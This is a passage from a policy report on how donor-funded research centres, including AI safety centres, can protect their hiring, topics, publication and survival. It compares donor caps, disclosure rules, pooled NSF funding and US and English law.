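A donation committee decides only whether to accept a gift. Once the money has arrived, a centre's independence depends on rules about what the donor may do and what outsiders may see. Universities can keep donors out of appointments fairly reliably if they choose to. Disclosure in research papers works badly because researchers have to volunteer the information. Almost nothing guarantees a centre's survival. Public money is the obvious alternative to donors, but in the United States it also came with demands in 2025.

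### Keeping donors out of appointments

The AAUP's *Recommended Principles to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships* (2014) is the fullest American statement of this rule. It calls for academics to hold a majority on any committee a university shares with a funder, and to have sole control of hiring, promotion, teaching and the evaluation of research. Under these principles, a donor could sit on a centre's advisory board but not on the panel that picks its director.

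The principles bind nobody until a university adopts them, so the report includes an appendix with wording for faculty handbooks and union contracts. A union contract is the better place for them, because a professor can bring a grievance if the university breaks it, while administrators can often rewrite a handbook. But a 1980 Supreme Court ruling made it hard for professors at private universities, such as MIT and Georgetown, to bargain collectively.

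CAUT, the Canadian professors' association that later censured the University of Toronto over the Azarova affair, had already written rules for donors who pay for a whole centre. Its *Guiding Principles for University Collaborations* (2012) covers these gifts as well as corporate deals such as the University of Alberta's $10 million collaboration with Imperial Oil. In 2013 CAUT examined twelve Canadian agreements and found that seven had no specific protection for academic freedom and only five gave academics an unrestricted right to publish. The twelve may not be typical, because CAUT represents professors and chose the agreements itself, but universities with lawyers had signed all of them.

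Universities seem able to exclude donors from hiring without losing much funding, since the Koch Foundation kept making agreements with universities after it gave up its role in appointments. If a donor did withdraw over this rule, that would be useful evidence that it wanted influence over appointments.

Donors can easily get around the rule, though, by naming the scholar in the gift, complaining to a fundraiser as David Spiro did at Toronto, or paying an outside employer such as BERI. A university can forbid fundraisers to pass on such complaints, but it cannot easily ban gifts to named professors, since the professors have often asked for them.

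### Publishing gift agreements

Publishing donor agreements protects independence mainly before they are signed. An administrator who knows that colleagues will read a contract has a reason to strike out a clause that would embarrass the university. There is some evidence for this from George Mason University, whose president disowned the donors' role in hiring once the agreements were public.

None of the main AI centres seems to publish its gift agreements in full. Open Philanthropy publishes grant summaries, which is more than most funders provide, but these are a poor substitute for the wording of the clause that lets the funder stop paying.

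Donors may reasonably want some details kept private, such as their family's finances or the timing of payments. A university could meet most of these concerns by publishing only the terms on appointments, research topics, publication and termination. It would also have to publish later amendments and refuse confidentiality clauses like the one in Munich.

Even a published contract does not show unwritten influence. Jeffrey Epstein helped bring Joscha Bach to MIT without any contractual right to do so. The contract may also be held by a separate foundation that public records law does not cover, as students at George Mason discovered.

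### Disclosing funding in papers

Most journals ask authors to declare their funding and competing interests. The best recent test of whether they do so is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), which examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It searched public data for funding, joint work or jobs that linked the articles' authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft during the three to five years that the journals ask about.

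A reader could find a tie to one of the four companies in 20% of the articles, but at least 49% had one. Among the 227 articles with an explicit declaration of no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The researchers counted a tie to any of the four companies, even if the article was about a different company's platform, and some scientists would think that too strict. But their search also missed many ties. It found only 14% of the years in which a company had funded journal editors when they checked it against the editors' CVs.

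Secrecy about industry ties matters partly because the ties follow a pattern. Articles on how people spread misinformation had more links to industry than expected, and articles on platform dynamics had fewer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot tell whether companies drew researchers towards studying users' behaviour or picked those who already studied it. Readers could not have noticed the pattern from the articles without honest disclosure.

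Researchers at AI centres may disclose gifts from foundations more readily, since a grant from a respected foundation is good for a CV. Disclosure is weaker when donors give a centre general support, because a doctoral student whose salary comes from the centre may thank only the centre, and readers then have to find out who funds it. A centre could fix this by publishing a dated list of donors and amounts and asking its researchers to refer to it in every paper.

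Readers may not make good use of disclosures, however. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites work by Cain and colleagues showing that people do not discount a biased expert's claims enough after disclosure, and that disclosure can increase their trust in the expert. In Cain's best-known experiment, advisers earned more when the people they advised guessed too high. Advisers who disclosed this exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. Disclosure is therefore more useful to people who study a whole field than to the reader of one paper.

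### Limiting, replacing or refusing a donor

A centre could limit the share of its income that comes from any one donor. No prominent AI centre seems to have such a rule, probably because a centre that relies on one large donor could lose most of its budget. Suppose a centre spends $2 million a year, gets $1.8 million of that from one donor, and adopts a cap of 50%. If the other donors cannot give more than their present $200,000, the centre can accept only $200,000 from the large donor, and its budget falls to $400,000. To keep its $2 million budget, it would have to raise $1 million from the other donors, five times what they give now.

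American tax law sets a milder limit of this kind. Many charities must draw at least a third of their support from the public, and a single private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Universities are exempt because they qualify as schools. The rule can still affect nonprofits that raise money from a few rich people, although gifts that reach them through another public charity generally count in full.

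A cap also fails if money listed under separate donors comes from the same source. Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, would look like two donors in CSER's accounts. For a small centre, it is more practical to hold a reserve large enough to pay every salary for a year after the largest donor leaves. Staff would have time to look for other work or other funders, and the director could publish an unwelcome paper without putting salaries at immediate risk.

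An endowed professorship gives stronger protection to one person, because a tenured holder can change subject or criticise the donor, but the junior staff remain on soft money. A centre could try to build an endowment gradually out of its annual income. If it set aside $200,000 a year for ten years and earned 4% above inflation, it would have

$200,000 × (1.04¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $2.4 million.

At a payout of 4.5%, that yields about $108,000 a year, enough to fund roughly half a professor's post. Few donors of restricted gifts would let a centre save their money this way, especially if they think the work is urgent. A donor also still has influence after giving an endowment if the university hopes for another gift, as Beverly Gage found at Yale.

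Some organisations refuse one kind of donor. The AI Now Institute, which began at New York University in 2017 and later became independent, studies the power of technology companies and does not take their money. The rule is clear, and outsiders can check it against a list of funders. It suits work on regulation, where a company may lose billions if a recommendation becomes law.

Most academics seem able to do without corporate money. Large technology companies funded about 10% of the papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025), and public and non-profit bodies were the main funders. The companies' true share may be higher if AI researchers report their funding as incompletely as social media researchers do. The figures also predate the steep rise in the cost of working with the most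 capable models. Refusing a company's help is harder for an engineer who needs its computers than for a philosopher.

A policy of refusing corporate money does not cover personal wealth. Open Philanthropy is not a company, but its money comes largely from a co-founder of Facebook. A centre that also refused this money would have turned away the source of most funding for university AI safety research. Refusing corporate money removes funders with a direct commercial interest but makes the centre more dependent on foundations.

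### Pooled funding and the National Science Foundation

In pooled funding, a donor pays into a programme that somebody else runs. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures did this with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme. It funded research on the safety of machine-learning systems, including in conditions their designers did not foresee. The NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, in October 2023.

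The partners settled the topic before any scientist applied. The NSF published the call, but Open Philanthropy had been funding the subject for years and would hardly have paid for a programme on something else. Researchers then wrote their own proposals. Under the NSF's normal procedure, outside scientists review the applications, a programme officer recommends which to fund, and other NSF officials approve the awards. A donor may be able to comment or observe, depending on its agreement with the agency, but a researcher who has annoyed the donor has a much better chance of funding this way than by applying to the donor directly.

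Joint funding gives the donor more influence over topics, even though the donor gives up the choice of people. If a donor puts $5 million into a programme and an agency adds $5 million that it would otherwise have spent on different subjects, the donor has directed $10 million towards its topic, half of it public money. Merit review does not undo this, because the reviewers compare only the proposals that fit the call.

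The NSF had used a similar arrangement with Amazon for research on fairness in AI, and stated that the company would play no part in selecting proposals. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler objected in *Nature* in 2019 that Amazon still had the means to promote projects that suited it. After the agency has chosen the winners, a company can use its own data and engineers to help the ones it prefers. A foundation can similarly offer its favourites a second grant.

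Pooled funding has a longer record in research on air pollution. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has received its core funding from both the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry since 1980. In 2000 it published a reanalysis that largely confirmed two studies linking fine particles to early death, a finding that went against the industry's interests. The institute's two sponsors wanted different answers, so each had a reason to watch the other. The NSF and Open Philanthropy, by contrast, broadly agreed that AI safety deserved more research. Their partnership protected applicants from favouritism, but it did not bring in a funder with different priorities.

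### What the law requires universities to disclose

American law treats a donor's nationality as more important than the size or terms of the gift. Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities to report foreign gifts and contracts worth more than $250,000 in a year. If the source is not a government, universities have to report only its country, not its name (Quinn, 2026, *The Legal Battle to Reveal Universities’ Foreign Funders*).

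The law on disclosing foreign gifts misses nearly all the important money for AI centres. Georgetown received almost $1.5 billion in foreign gifts and contracts between 1992 and 2025, according to *New Portal Reveals GU's Foreign Contracts, Gifts Amid Federal Scrutiny* (Jamil, 2026). But the law doesn't cover Open Philanthropy's $102 million for CSET, at the same university, or Stephen Schwarzman's $350 million for MIT, because that money is American.

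No general federal law requires universities to disclose domestic gifts or their terms. Private foundations have to list their grants in public tax returns, so readers can sometimes find a gift there. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative is a limited company and does not have to list its own spending this way. People who give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that passes on the money, can stay anonymous.

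Even the rules on foreign funding are in dispute. The first Trump administration began to demand the names of large private donors about six years ago. For years the Education Department told universities that it would not release the names, but it later decided to do so. It postponed publication four times in July and August 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Brandeis Center urges Education Dept. to release delayed foreign funding data*. The Association of American Universities sued to block the release and won a preliminary injunction and stay, as NASFAA's *AAU Wins Preliminary Injunction and Stay in Lawsuit* reported. The universities' complaint is reasonable, since some donors gave when the government was promising confidentiality. A clear rule announced before donors give would avoid this problem.

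Disclosure has let journalists check universities' claims about foreign money, but it has also given material to an American government hostile to universities. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* used federal records to identify payments from organisations on American watch lists. *DOJ probing Harvard over 'China-based' financial aid programs* (Rowe, 2026) reports that the Justice Department cited an audit of Harvard's foreign-funding disclosures when it opened a civil rights inquiry into financial aid funded from China. Universities that expect the government to use their reports against them will disclose as little as the law allows.

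In England the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 gives scholars more direct protection. Since August 2025 universities have had to protect academics from losing their jobs or chances of promotion for voicing controversial but lawful opinions, and applicants for academic posts have similar protection. If a donor persuaded an English university to reject a candidate because of her published views, the university would probably be breaking the law. The Act does not entitle academics to a research centre, so it would have done little for FHI's staff unless they could show that Oxford was punishing them for their ideas.

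The Act would also require universities to report foreign funding, but that part is not in force. The Department for Education's *Free speech rules to protect academic freedom come into force* (2025) announced that the government would keep this requirement under review while assessing a separate register of foreign influence. The regulator, the Office for Students, can already demand information about suspected foreign interference, including funding. If ministers brought the reporting rules into force, Oxford might have to report gifts from Americans such as Schwarzman, unless the rules exempted allied countries.

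| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US: report foreign gifts and contracts above $250,000 a year | In force, with a court fight over publishing private donors' names |
| US: report domestic gifts and their terms | No general federal duty on universities |
| US: DETERRENT Act, which would tighten foreign reporting | Supporters were still urging Congress to pass it in September |
| England: protect and promote academic freedom | In force since 1 August 2025 |
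| England: complaints to the regulator by staff and visiting speakers | Open since 1 September 2026, for later events only |
| England: two new conditions of registration on free speech | Apply from 1 April 2027 |
| England: report foreign funding | Not in force |

It is too early to know whether the English law works. In March 2025 the regulator fined the University of Sussex £585,000 over a policy on transgender people, in a case that did not involve a donor, but the university won its High Court challenge in April 2026. The regulator has since amended its guidance. Dickinson (2026), in *The tone has changed on free speech, but the architecture hasn’t*, argues that the new conditions still turn suggestions for good practice into signs of a breach. In November 2026 the regulator was still looking for a way to measure whether the rules had changed anything, according to *OfS looking at ways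 to test if free speech changes are working* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

### Public money and its conditions

Government grants have advantages over gifts. Scientists usually judge the applications, the rules are public, and no single official can fund a whole field out of personal enthusiasm. For most of the past half-century, American professors had little reason to fear losing a grant because of their university's politics.

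In April 2025 the Trump administration, which had accused Harvard of failing to deal with antisemitism, sent the university a list of demands. They included an outside audit of the range of opinion in each department, and new appointments wherever the audit found too little. Harvard refused, and the government cut more than $2 billion of its research money. The government wanted to influence appointments throughout a university, whereas the Koch Foundation had obtained a say over a few economists at Florida State.

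Judge Allison Burroughs ruled in September 2025 that the Trump administration's cuts to Harvard's funding were illegal retaliation for the university's refusal to change its governance and policies. She also found that the research that lost funding had little connection to discrimination against Jews (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge’s authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*). In July 2026, Princeton and 35 other universities backed Harvard in the appeal (The Daily Princetonian, 2026, *Princeton continues to back Harvard in lawsuit against federal government*).

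The appeal depends largely on which court may order the government to pay. At a hearing in October 2026, the government's lawyer accepted that an ordinary federal court could hear Harvard's free speech claims, but argued that a dispute over terminated grants is a contract matter and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims (Moody, 2026, *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings*). "There's no First Amendment right to money," the lawyer told the judges, who seemed sceptical (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts*). If the government wins this point, a university could prove that officials had punished it for its views and still have to start again in another court to get its grants back.

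The administration also tried offering rewards. In October 2025 it invited nine universities, including MIT, to sign a compact that promised them better access to federal money if they accepted conditions on admissions, tuition fees and the treatment of conservative ideas. MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, declined and wrote that scientific funding should depend on scientific merit alone.

Harvard's case shows one advantage of public money. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a university can sue when officials cut its grants to punish its opinions. A private foundation breaks no law if it declines to renew a grant because it disliked a paper. But Harvard could spend more than a year in court because it has the largest university endowment in the world, while a centre with eight researchers and six months of savings would have closed before the first ruling.

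A centre's independence is probably safest when its money comes from several sources, such as a foundation, a research council and teaching, because funders who want different things are unlikely to object to the same paper. Cambridge's centres are closer to this mix than CHAI or FHI ever were.

### Which decisions does each safeguard protect?

The ratings below are judgments based on the cases and studies above, because hardly anyone has compared centres with and without these safeguards.

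| Safeguard | Hiring | Topics | Publication | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors excluded from appointments | Strong on university posts, weak on outside payrolls | None | Slight | None |
| Published gift agreements | Strong against written vetoes | Moderate: exposes narrow purposes | Strong against written restrictions | Slight: shows who can stop paying |
| Funding disclosed in papers | None | Slight: lets others look for patterns | Weak, because many authors omit ties | None |
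| Cap on one donor's share | Moderate | Moderate if donors' views differ | Moderate | Good if other donors exist, otherwise harmful |
| Endowed posts | Weak if the terms favour a viewpoint | Strong for a tenured holder | Strong for a tenured holder | Strong for the post, weak for the team |
| No corporate money | Strong against companies only | Strong against companies only | Strong against companies only | Negative: fewer funders |
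| Pooled funding | Moderate: the donor no longer picks the lead scientists | Weak: the donor helps to set the subject | Good | Weak: the programme can end |
| Foreign-gift reporting | Slight | Slight | Slight | None |
| English academic freedom law | Good on paper, untested against donors | Moderate | Good on paper, untested against donors | None |
| Public grants | Usually good, but at risk in the US since 2025 | Moderate: agencies have priorities too | Usually good | Moderate: grants end and governments change |
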